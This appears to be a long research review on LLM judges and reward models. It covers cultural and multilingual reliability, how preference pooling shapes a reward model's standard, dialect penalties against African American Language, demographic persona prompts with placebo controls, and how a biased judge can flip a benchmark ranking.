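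Adding definitions and examples of each type of error to the prompt raised Gemma 4 31B's recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 barely changed. Prompts can help a model use what it already knows but can't replace cultural knowledge it never learned, so the small effect is consistent with missing knowledge. A model could also know a custom and fail to connect it with the text.

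Judges do much better when the prompt points them to the cultural issue. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes ordinary requests that contain a culturally sensitive detail, such as a plan to throw away bread, which people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. GPT-5.2 judged whether a chatbot's reply recognized the problem. On 350 replies from seven countries, it agreed with native speakers 87.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B had kappas of 0.77 and 0.71 on replies from five of those countries.

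The judge's task was much easier here than in *JuICE*. The judge's prompt named the country and included a short version of the request containing only the problematic plan. The judge mainly had to check whether the reply mentioned that problem, whereas in *JuICE* it had to find an unknown number of errors in a long text. A judge may therefore be reliable at checking for a known cultural problem but poor at discovering one.

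Choi and colleagues also had only one human rater per country, and they reported a single agreement rate for all the countries combined. If agreement were 90% in six countries and 73% in the seventh, the overall rate would still be about 87.6%. The result is good evidence that judges can do this narrow task in several countries, but not that they do it equally well in each.

### Weak command of a language

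Researchers can isolate the effect of language by giving a judge the same content in several languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu that did this with 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, was only about 0.3. Agreement was even lower for languages with little text available for training. Larger models and models with multilingual training weren't more consistent.

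Judgments about culture seem especially sensitive to language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026) had six judges evaluate 356 chatbot replies in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The judges answered yes or no to six questions, including whether a reply was helpful and whether it took account of cultural cues in the request. Cultural sensitivity was the least stable criterion. On replies to requests about violence and similar dangers, Gemma 3 27B's agreement with itself across the six languages (alpha) was 1.00 for helpfulness and 0.02 for cultural sensitivity.

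On requests for advice, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on cultural sensitivity matched across languages 96% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. When a judge gives nearly every reply the same verdict, a few differences between languages can bring alpha close to zero, so the low alpha doesn't mean the judge was inconsistent on most replies.

These changes may have causes other than poor reading. A machine translation can lose a polite form of address, which would make the translated reply less culturally sensitive than the original. A judge could also reasonably expect different manners in Hindi and English.

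Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text can raise or lower its scores, so it isn't a dependable solution. Mehrabi and colleagues tested four open-weight judges in 27 languages, mostly on good human-written texts. Translated instructions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, compared with English instructions. The largest drop in any language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. Gemma's increase may have little to do with language, because its scores were unusually low with the basic English prompt and in the normal range with other prompts.

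The judges also disagreed about which prompts led to higher scores. The rank correlation between judges was 0.46 for translations involving English, French, German and Spanish, but only 0.04 for low-resource languages. Many scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for prompts to differ and can make their ranking unstable. Even so, a prompt that works for one judge in English may work poorly for another judge in Yoruba.

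### Different values

A judge's values are the hardest cause to establish because researchers first have to rule out the other two. VOIR DIRE comes closest to doing this. Its questions were short, and switching between English and Chinese barely changed the results, so weak command of a language is an unlikely explanation. The two pools of people also recognized the same images but rated them differently, so they most likely disagreed because their tastes differ.

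The judges' mismatch with the US raters is harder to interpret. Researchers could investigate it by asking a judge to predict how each group would rate an item, and then asking for its own rating. If it predicted both groups' ratings accurately but its own ratings matched only one group's, its standard would be closer to that group's. If it couldn't predict one group's ratings, it might lack knowledge of that group.

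The persona prompts in VOIR DIRE are roughly such a test, because they told judges to answer as a typical American would. Even with the best combination of judge and prompt, the ratings of Chinese images were more than a point away from the US raters' on average. Different values can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that could predict how harshly these raters scored the images and could use the bottom of the scale should have come closer when told to answer as an American.

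## How training sets a judge's standard

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then adjusts it to write the kind of response people want. Much of that adjustment relies on preference data, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The developer can use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train a chatbot to write responses that score highly. The raters' standards can therefore reach an LLM judge in two ways. A prompted judge is usually a chatbot with this kind of training, and researchers also use reward models directly as judges.

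### Who supplied the preferences

Developers have published little about the people who made these choices. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) describe them as typically crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The researchers found only patchy documentation of who those workers were, in technical reports, general surveys of crowd work and the notes to some open datasets. PRISM, a newer collection, is an exception because it records each rater's background.

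Some "preferences" don't come from raters. In RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, some pairs match a strong model's response with a weak model's and count the strong model's as better. So with most training data, nobody can check whether a judge's lean reflects the makeup of the original rater pool, but researchers can work out what the training method does when raters disagree.

### Pooling opposite preferences

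Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater prefers a is 50%, and if a scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

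The formula has no term for who made the choice, so disagreement between two groups of raters can produce the same scores as indecision within one group. For the user who can't work on Saturday, suppose 70% of raters always choose the long, apologetic reply to her manager and 30% always choose the short one. The best fit scores the long reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The difference would be the same if there were only one kind of rater and each chose the long reply 70% of the time.

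When this reward model serves as a judge, it picks the reply with the higher score. That is always the long one, so the judge always agrees with the larger group and never with the smaller one. If the split were 51% to 49%, the long reply's lead would shrink to 0.04 points, but the verdicts would stay the same.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context". Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that reading about the grant gives a low-income student 10 points of benefit and takes 1 point away from a high-income student. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning the grant raises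 the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the choices still go against it, because raters only pick between two responses and don't indicate how much they care.

### Why the majority doesn't always win

With more than two responses, the larger group can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of being chosen over the alternatives:

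BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b), summed over all n responses b

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who choose a over b.

Suppose there are now three replies to the manager. Sixty percent of the raters like brevity and rank the replies, from best to worst, short, medium, long. The other 40 percent find the short reply rude and rank them medium, long, short. The table shows how often raters choose the reply in each row over the one in each column. It leaves out comparisons of a reply with itself, which add the same amount to every count.

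| Reply | Over short | Over medium | Over long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium reply gets the highest score, although 60% of the raters prefer the short one to both alternatives. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares gives scores of 0 for short, 0.31 for medium and −1.24 for long. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters would choose medium over short, but only 40% do.

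The medium reply wins because the long reply is in the data, even though hardly anyone wants the long one. Everyone prefers medium to long, which raises medium's average. Without the long reply, short would win by 60% to 40%. A reward model can therefore learn one group's standard or another's depending on what other responses were in the training data, as well as on how many raters each group had. Raters can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% had claimed to like the long reply better than the medium one, the short reply would have won.

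The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. Real preference datasets don't meet these conditions, so the Borda count is a guide to how pooling works but won't predict any particular reward model exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also pooled two real standards from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce something harmful). A model trained only on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both. The two sets of choices differed in the raters' instructions, not their demographics, but a reward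 model handles both kinds of difference in the same way.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model's standard comes from the language model it is built on as well as from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of starting model has a lasting effect. The researchers had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Both companies are American, so the models' country of origin doesn't explain the difference.

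Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for each. The gap between them was widest at the start of training and took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to narrow substantially. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training. An earlier pair of reward models from other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preference pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves part of the starting model.

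The study shows that two developers could collect ratings from the same people and still end up with judges that have different standards, so even a perfectly representative pool of raters would not guarantee a representative judge. However, the study used one-word answers, which are very different from grading an email, and it didn't compare the models with demographic groups.

### Whose opinions reward models match

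*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured the result of this training by comparing seven open reward models with demographic groups. Elle paired each survey question with each of its possible answers and recorded the score r that each model gave the pair. Elle then turned the scores for each question into a distribution with the formula that Occhipinti and colleagues used for log-probabilities, replacing ℓ with r.

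Elle used two sources of human answers. OpinionQA has 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, with the answers of 60 groups in the US. Its answers have a natural order, so Elle used the similarity score s, based on Earth Mover's Distance. For PRISM, where the answers have no order, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, m = (p + q)/2:

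JSD(p, q) = √[½ Σ p_k log₂(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log₂(q_k/m_k)]

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The match is 1 minus the distance.

The overall match depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.930 for Pythia 7B, a model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, to 0.732 for Beaver, a model built for research on safety training. The differences between groups within any one model were smaller than this gap.

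The order of the groups was more stable. Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by how well each model matched them, and the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with family incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

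The models didn't agree equally about every characteristic, as these average rank correlations on OpinionQA show:

| Characteristic | Rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Gender | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Some of the low average correlations are hard to interpret because the characteristic has only two groups, such as men and women. Two models then rank the groups either the same way (a correlation of 1) or the opposite way (−1). If six of the seven models rank them one way and the seventh ranks them the other way, 15 of the 21 pairs of models agree and 6 disagree, so the average correlation is 9/21, or 0.43. The figure for gender matches this six-to-one split, and the figure for citizenship matches a five-to-two split. Education has more than two levels,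 so its 0.42 means that the models ordered them only roughly alike, which makes the finding about education less secure than the one about income. On PRISM the orders were less consistent, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the characteristic.

### Why the education results differ

Prompted judges, by contrast, have tended to be closer to people with more education. The instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to college-educated raters when judging the politeness of workplace emails, and the chatbots in Patel and colleagues' legal study were closer to people with a bachelor's degree.

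This may be partly because the tasks have little in common. Whether an email is polite depends on conventions that people learn in offices and universities, while OpinionQA includes questions such as whether robots will take over the respondent's job. Even among text ratings, which raters a model matches best depends on the task, since most of Occhipinti's instruction-tuned models matched the least educated raters best on offensiveness. Reward models are also trained to compare chatbot responses, so a bare survey answer such as "A somewhat good thing" is an unusual input for them.

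The models are also from different periods. Elle's seven reward models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so findings about them may not hold for the reward models behind the chatbots of 2026.

The measure itself may also be responsible. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) asked 43 language models questions from a US census survey. It found that how evenly each group's answers were spread could explain how well a model appeared to match that group, regardless of the model's training data. This is the vague-judge problem described earlier. A model that scores all the answers almost equally gets a higher s with a group whose answers are spread out, even though it has no opinion.

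If several of Elle's models had fairly flat distributions, they would all rank the groups in roughly the same order, with the most divided groups first. That would explain the stable order and perhaps the poor match with the political extremes, whose members may answer more uniformly. But the 2023 study tested language models, not reward models, so this is only a plausible explanation. Ranking the groups by their similarity to a completely flat distribution would test it. If the two rankings were similar, Elle's would be weak evidence of whose opinions the reward models had learned.

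These doubts don't show that reward models favor the college-educated instead. The evidence doesn't yet support a general claim about which level of education a judge's training favors.

### A penalty for dialect

Training can also lead a judge to disadvantage a group because of how its members write. African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, it can leave out "is", as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A judge that scores a good answer lower because it is in AAL applies a standard of correct English that many AAL speakers don't share, even if it rates the content as they would.

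Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They used a program to rewrite the items in AAL, applying ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules that AAL speakers had checked. All 17 models identified the better response less often in AAL than in standard English. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, from between 70% and 89% in standard English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the item was in standard English, but preferred the response that revealed the PIN when the item was in AAL.

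The models also scored the AAL version of a response lower than the standard version, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. These are substantial penalties, since by convention an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

But the penalty did not appear consistently on text written by people. Mire and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in AAL with a human rewrite in standard English. Six models significantly favored standard English, nine significantly favored AAL, and two showed no significant difference. The tweets came without a prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model and weakens this test. Still, AAL-speaking students had rated the naturalness of text from the pronunciation rules at only 3.01 out of 5, so some of the large penalty on the earlier rewritten items may come from awkward text rather than from AAL.

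When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 models preferred a reply in standard English to one in AAL. Whether this is a fault depends on what AAL speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used AAL than when it used standard English.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models and found no uniform penalty for AAL. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in AAL. Scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems, higher with AAL for logic and planning problems, and not significantly different for math. All the effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. Because only the problem's wording changed, the results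 show how asking in AAL affects scores, but the study did not test answers written in AAL.

Another 2026 paper, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, still found a preference for standard English in all six open-weight models it tested, even when the user was writing in African American English. It found that grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly.

The format of the judgment can matter as well. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same meaning in AAL and in standard English. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version as more articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When they saw both together, most of the gaps grew. Effect sizes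 rose by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, though other versions of Llama didn't consistently show an increase. The models rated how tweets come across rather than whether answers are good, but many benchmarks also show a judge two answers side by side.

A similar contrast appears between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) had reward models score identical content in several languages one at a time, and English got the lowest scores. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges chose between answers in different languages, and most preferred the English answer whether or not it was correct. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the judging format may not fully explain the difference. But a judge that seems fair to a language or dialect when it scores answers one at a time could still be unfair when it compares answers.

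It is less clear how training produces a dialect penalty. Mire and colleagues showed that AAL is rare in preference datasets, which could explain why accuracy drops. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two AI graders took the most marks off for informal language in math, programming and essays, even when instructed not to. The paper suggests that earlier in training, models learn mostly from formal text and come to associate informal writing with poor quality.

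In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle found that words and word fragments that occur only in the dialect texts scored higher on their own than those that occur only in the standard ones. Any penalty on AAL must therefore come from how the words combine or the setting in which they appear, not from the words themselves. To test whether scarce data causes the penalty, researchers could train two reward models from the same starting model, give one of them additional comparisons written and rated by AAL speakers, and see whether its penalty is smaller.

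## Telling a judge to answer as a member of a group

If an LLM judge matches one group's ratings poorly, an obvious remedy is demographic prompting, which adds one line to the prompt telling the judge to answer as a member of that group. Cultural personas brought judges closer to American and Chinese raters when the persona fitted the image. The results for race and gender within the US are much less encouraging.

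### What a profile should change

Occhipinti and colleagues ran their 23 models again with a profile at the top of the prompt, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". A profile named one or two of a person's gender, age, race and education. The effect on the judge's match with that group is

Δs = s(p₁, q) − s(p₀, q)

where p₀ is the judge's distribution without the profile, p₁ is its distribution with the profile, and q is the group's distribution. A positive value means that the profile brought the judge closer to the group.

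A better match doesn't prove that the judge has adopted the group's standard, as the Reddit comment about male politicians shows. The four men and the four women both gave it an average of 2.5 for offensiveness, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.47 without a profile. Llama averaged 2.45 when told that it was a man, and its match with the men (s) rose from 0.76 to 0.91. It averaged 1.20 when told that it was a woman, with a probability of 84% on "not offensive at all". Its match with the women still rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, even though its average went from about one point above theirs to 1.3 points below.

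Occhipinti and colleagues therefore add a second test: the profile should move the judge's average rating by as much as the group differs from the average of all raters, and in the same direction. Let d be the group's difference from that average, e the judge's error relative to the same average, and t the shift that the profile causes. The judge's distance from the group is

- e − d without the profile
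- e + t − d with the profile

If t equals d, the judge has adjusted correctly for the group and only its general error e remains. But the distance also shrinks if t happens to cancel e, which requires no knowledge of the group.

### Who gains and who loses

Averaged over all groups, the profiles had almost no effect on instruction-tuned judges. They improved the match with people for five of the 12 models, made no difference for two and reduced it for the other five. Without a profile, larger models matched people better than smaller ones did, but across all 23 models, size had practically no correlation with how much a profile helped (0.016).

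The average effect is near zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles improved the match with White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education, but reduced it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues summarize this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, which fits race better than education. The match fell most for Black raters, by 0.033, or 0.13 points on the five-point scale.

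Most of the harm was in rating offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 (0.30 points) for Black raters, by 0.035 each for Asian raters and women, and by 0.087 (0.35 points) for Black women. Without a profile, the gap between White and Black raters on this task was only 0.023. Telling a judge that it was Black therefore reduced its match with Black raters by about three times the gap that such a prompt would be meant to close. On politeness, no minority profile reduced the match.

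The losses held up better than the gains in a second version of the prompt, where an interviewer asked the judge to introduce itself and the judge stated its own race or gender. This version lowered Δs for instruction-tuned models by 0.020 on average and made Δs negative for all 16 groups, including White raters and men.

### Why the profiles look like stereotypes

On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 above the overall average for offensiveness. Giving instruction-tuned judges a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times the real difference. For Black women, the real difference was 0.061 and the profile raised ratings by 0.104. Women as a whole were only 0.003 above the average, but their profile raised ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping. The profile seems to trigger an assumption that the group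 is easily offended, which exaggerates a real difference for Black raters and creates one for women, whose ratings were close to average.

However, the exaggeration doesn't explain most of the lost match. If a judge already rates every comment at least as offensive as the group does, raising its ratings lowers s by the same amount. The results were close to this: a shift of 0.080 for Black raters lowered s by 0.074, and a shift of 0.039 for women lowered it by 0.035. This suggests that the judges were already too strict on most comments, so even a correct shift of 0.052 would probably have made the match worse. The evidence for a stereotype is therefore the size of the shifts rather than the loss of match.

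Without a profile, the judges rated politeness at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for the human raters, so almost any increase brought them closer to the human average. Asian raters scored the emails 0.027 below the overall average, at about 0.55, but the Asian profile raised instruction-tuned judges' ratings by 0.029. A judge that goes from 0.38 to 0.41 gets closer to the Asian raters' average, even though Asian raters differ from the overall average in the opposite direction. Only 5 of the 11 race and gender profiles moved judges in the direction of the group's real difference. The gains on politeness therefore come mostly from correcting the judges' general tendency to rate too low.

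Base models matched every group's ratings more closely when given a profile. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces the uneven effect. But the base models' gains may also come from a general correction to their ratings. Their offensiveness ratings started too high, and the profiles lowered them by 0.070 for White raters, 0.044 for men and 0.026 for women, far more than any of these groups differs from the average. Instruction tuning clearly changes how a model responds to a profile, but the base models' gains are weak evidence that they represent the groups more accurately.

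### Placebo prompts

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a judge's answer. To find out how much of the change comes from the demographic content, Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both real and placebo profiles. The real profiles listed a rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo profiles listed irrelevant details, with a random height, zodiac sign, house number, favorite color and something the person enjoys, such as sleep. The table shows how many points, on average, each kind of profile moved the ratings on the five-point scale, compared with using no profile.

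| Judge | Task | Demographic profile | Placebo profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In three of the four cases, the placebo moved the ratings more than the demographics did. Schäfer and colleagues still consider the demographic effects more systematic, because the placebo effects didn't vary notably with the zodiac sign or house number. Their argument is only partly convincing, because GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.21 points for a Gemini and 0.29 for a Cancer, a wider gap than between White (0.18) and Black profiles (0.22). Age supports their argument better. Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 points for profiles aged 18–24 and 0.26 for those over 65, while the shifts for all 12 zodiac signs were between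 0.17 and 0.20.

These figures don't show whether ratings rose or fell. If a profile raises half of the ratings by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average change is 1, even though the average rating stays the same. Schäfer and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so some of the change may be random variation between runs.

A fuller test would run every text several times without a profile, with placebo profiles and with demographic profiles, and record the direction as well as the size of each change. Repeated runs of the same prompt would show the random variation, and the placebos would show the effect of adding any profile. Subtracting the placebo shift from a demographic profile's shift leaves the part due to the profile's content, which should equal the group's real difference.

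Occhipinti and colleagues used no placebo, but comparing two of their profiles is a rough substitute because any effect common to both cancels out. The next table shows this comparison for instruction-tuned judges, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Task | Difference between raters | Difference between profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Black minus White | Politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 |
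| Black minus White | Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Asian minus White | Offensiveness | +0.015 | +0.036 |
| Asian minus White | Politeness | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Asian minus White | Intimacy | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Women minus men | Offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Women minus men | Politeness | −0.004 | −0.011 |
| Women minus men | Intimacy | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The judges look somewhat more accurate here. The direction is right in six of the nine rows, and two of the differences are almost exactly right. One of these is the Asian profile on politeness, which looked wrong earlier because nearly every profile pushed politeness ratings up. The judges still show an invented gender difference on offensiveness, and they reverse the Black–White difference on politeness. The differences between raters are also uncertain, because few raters were Black or Asian. Without human ratings for comparison,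 a user couldn't tell which rows were right.

### How much a profile reveals about a person

A demographic prompt can only help if demographics partly predict how a person rates. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B on the ratings in DEMO. One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an ID number for the rater instead of demographics, so it could learn from the same person's other ratings.

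Demographics improved predictions on new texts for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but the person's ID number improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID alone. Demographics helped very little for people whose ratings weren't in the training data.

Orlikowski and colleagues found an explanation for the apparent conflict between the two results. Demographics helped most with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique. If only one rater is a Black man aged 35–39 with no education beyond high school, this description identifies him as well as an ID number does. Demographics gave no consistent gain for common profiles, so the model had apparently learned about individuals rather than groups.

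The small number of raters limits this finding. For offensiveness, the model that predicted new people's ratings was trained on ratings from 183 others. If 13% of them were Black, as in POPQUORN as a whole, that is about 24 people, which may be too few to separate a group's tendency from its members' quirks. The study shows that a model can't learn much from demographics in datasets of this size, but the groups may still rate differently.

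### Longer descriptions and abstaining

A more detailed description might work better than four characteristics. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave four models a description of a real person and asked which of two answers that person had preferred. Depending on the dataset, the description included demographics, personality traits or the person's own account of themselves. GPT-4 did best, choosing correctly 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

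That average includes an easy dataset, where one of the two answers openly reflects the description and GPT-4 scored 94.6%. It scored 73% on preferences between chatbot responses, 64% on opinion polls and 59% on reactions to upsetting news stories. Dong and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to descriptions that lack the relevant information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink.

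They therefore had the models rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's rating was at least 80, its answers were correct 80% of the time on opinion polls and 91% of the time on chatbot comparisons. A judge could abstain when its rating is lower, but it would abstain often, because GPT-4's rating was this high on only 16% of the poll questions and 12% of the chatbot comparisons. The weaker GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on polls when its certainty rating was high.

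A judge can be highly certain even when it has little information about the person. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from the description except religion, the number of poll questions GPT-4 was certain about fell from 480 to 10, as it should have. On chatbot responses, the number of certain cases fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was right in 88% of those 92. In many of those pairs, one response was probably just better, so nearly anyone would have chosen it, and group differences matter least in such cases.

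People find this task hard too. The majority vote of three human annotators who read the same descriptions was right on 63% of 300 poll questions, compared with 62% for GPT-4. These models are old now, but a stronger model can't recover information that isn't in the description.

### Showing the judge a person's past ratings

Past ratings avoid this problem because they show directly how someone judges. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either response or "neutral". They then watched a replay of their work and explained their choices aloud. The researchers gave four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one to eight of a person's earlier judgments and asked the models to predict that person's other judgments.

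Across all the settings tested, the examples raised accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. They were more useful with explanations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given eight judgments and the reasons for them, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Adding records of what the annotators clicked and how long they looked at it usually made the predictions worse.

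He and colleagues also ran a control in which the examples came from a different annotator. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness than with the person's own examples, so the models had learned something about the individual as well as the task.

However, averaged over the settings, the models' predictions were not significantly better than always giving each annotator's most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the annotator's answer about 36% of the time. Following the majority would always be wrong in these cases, while guessing randomly among three options would be right 33% of the time. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict. A simulated judge is thus least reliable for people with unusual standards, who would benefit most from one.

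### Asking for an estimate instead of a role

The strongest case for using models comes from asking them to predict a group's answers. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, instead of telling it to answer as a woman. A model asked this way can report that a group is divided, which a judge that gives a single rating can't do. The paper also cites *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, which found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate them.

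The test used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question. For men, women and non-binary people, the GPT models estimated the percentage of the group who would find a comment toxic more accurately than a single person did, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate the percentage, and their guesses varied more than the models' estimates.

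For women's ratings, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is possible because a small sample is very noisy. If a share f of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of k members' yes-or-no ratings has an expected squared error of

f(1 − f) / k

A model does better when its squared error is smaller than this. With f = 0.4 and k = 4, the raters' expected squared error is 0.06, or a typical error of 24 percentage points, so a model can equal four raters and still be far off. But many datasets have even fewer raters from a small group. POPQUORN has about one Black rater per comment, so a model's estimate could well be the better guide to what Black readers in general think.

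Amin and colleagues also found limits to this advantage. On DICES-350, the error of one open-weight OpenAI model grew as the group became more specific, for example from college graduates to Black women with a college degree. Part of that increase may be noise in the human ratings, because a narrow group in DICES-350 has only a handful of members. The error was also larger for Black raters than for White raters. Noise is less likely to explain this difference, since the dataset has 23 Black and 25 White raters.

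Letting a model reason before answering often made its estimates worse, especially for non-binary people. In the reasoning Amin and colleagues inspected, models tended to stop estimating how many people would object and instead decide whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

Asking about a group in the third person isn't enough to make a model reliable. Sun and colleagues asked older models how offensive "a White person" or a member of another group would find a text. Naming the group helped in some cases, such as when GPT-3.5 estimated how offensive Asian raters would find a comment. But it increased both GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors in predicting Black raters' judgments of politeness.

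A model can also estimate each group's view fairly well but miss the difference between them. Suppose 60% of men and 66% of non-binary people find a comment toxic, and the model answers 62% for both. Its errors are only 2 and 4 percentage points, but its estimates show none of the 6-point difference between the groups. Amin and colleagues tested how well estimates captured the differences between men and non-binary people on individual comments, and human estimators significantly outperformed most of the models.

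## What a judge's leaning does to a benchmark score

A judge that matches one group's ratings better than another's can put the wrong system at the top of a leaderboard if its disagreements with the other group mostly favor one system.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose a benchmark compares two chatbots, A and B, on 100 prompts. Group 1 makes up 60% of users and group 2 the other 40%. For simplicity, everyone within a group has the same preferences. Group 1 prefers A's answer on 70 prompts. Group 2 prefers A's answer on 15 of those 70 and B's on the other 85 prompts. The judge always agrees with group 1.

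| Number of prompts | Group 1 prefers | Group 2 prefers | Judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | A | A |
| 55 | A | B | A |
| 30 | B | B | B |

The judge reports a win rate of 70% for A. But if someone picked a user and a prompt at random, the chance that this user would prefer A's answer is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% = 42% + 6% = 48%

so by this user-weighted rate, B wins narrowly.

The usual validation wouldn't reveal the problem. Group 1 is the majority on every prompt, so the judge agrees with the majority label 100% of the time. It agrees with group 2 only 45% of the time, on the 15 + 30 = 45 prompts where the two groups agree. Its agreement with the average user is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 45% = 78%, close to the 81% agreement between pairs of people in the MT-Bench study.

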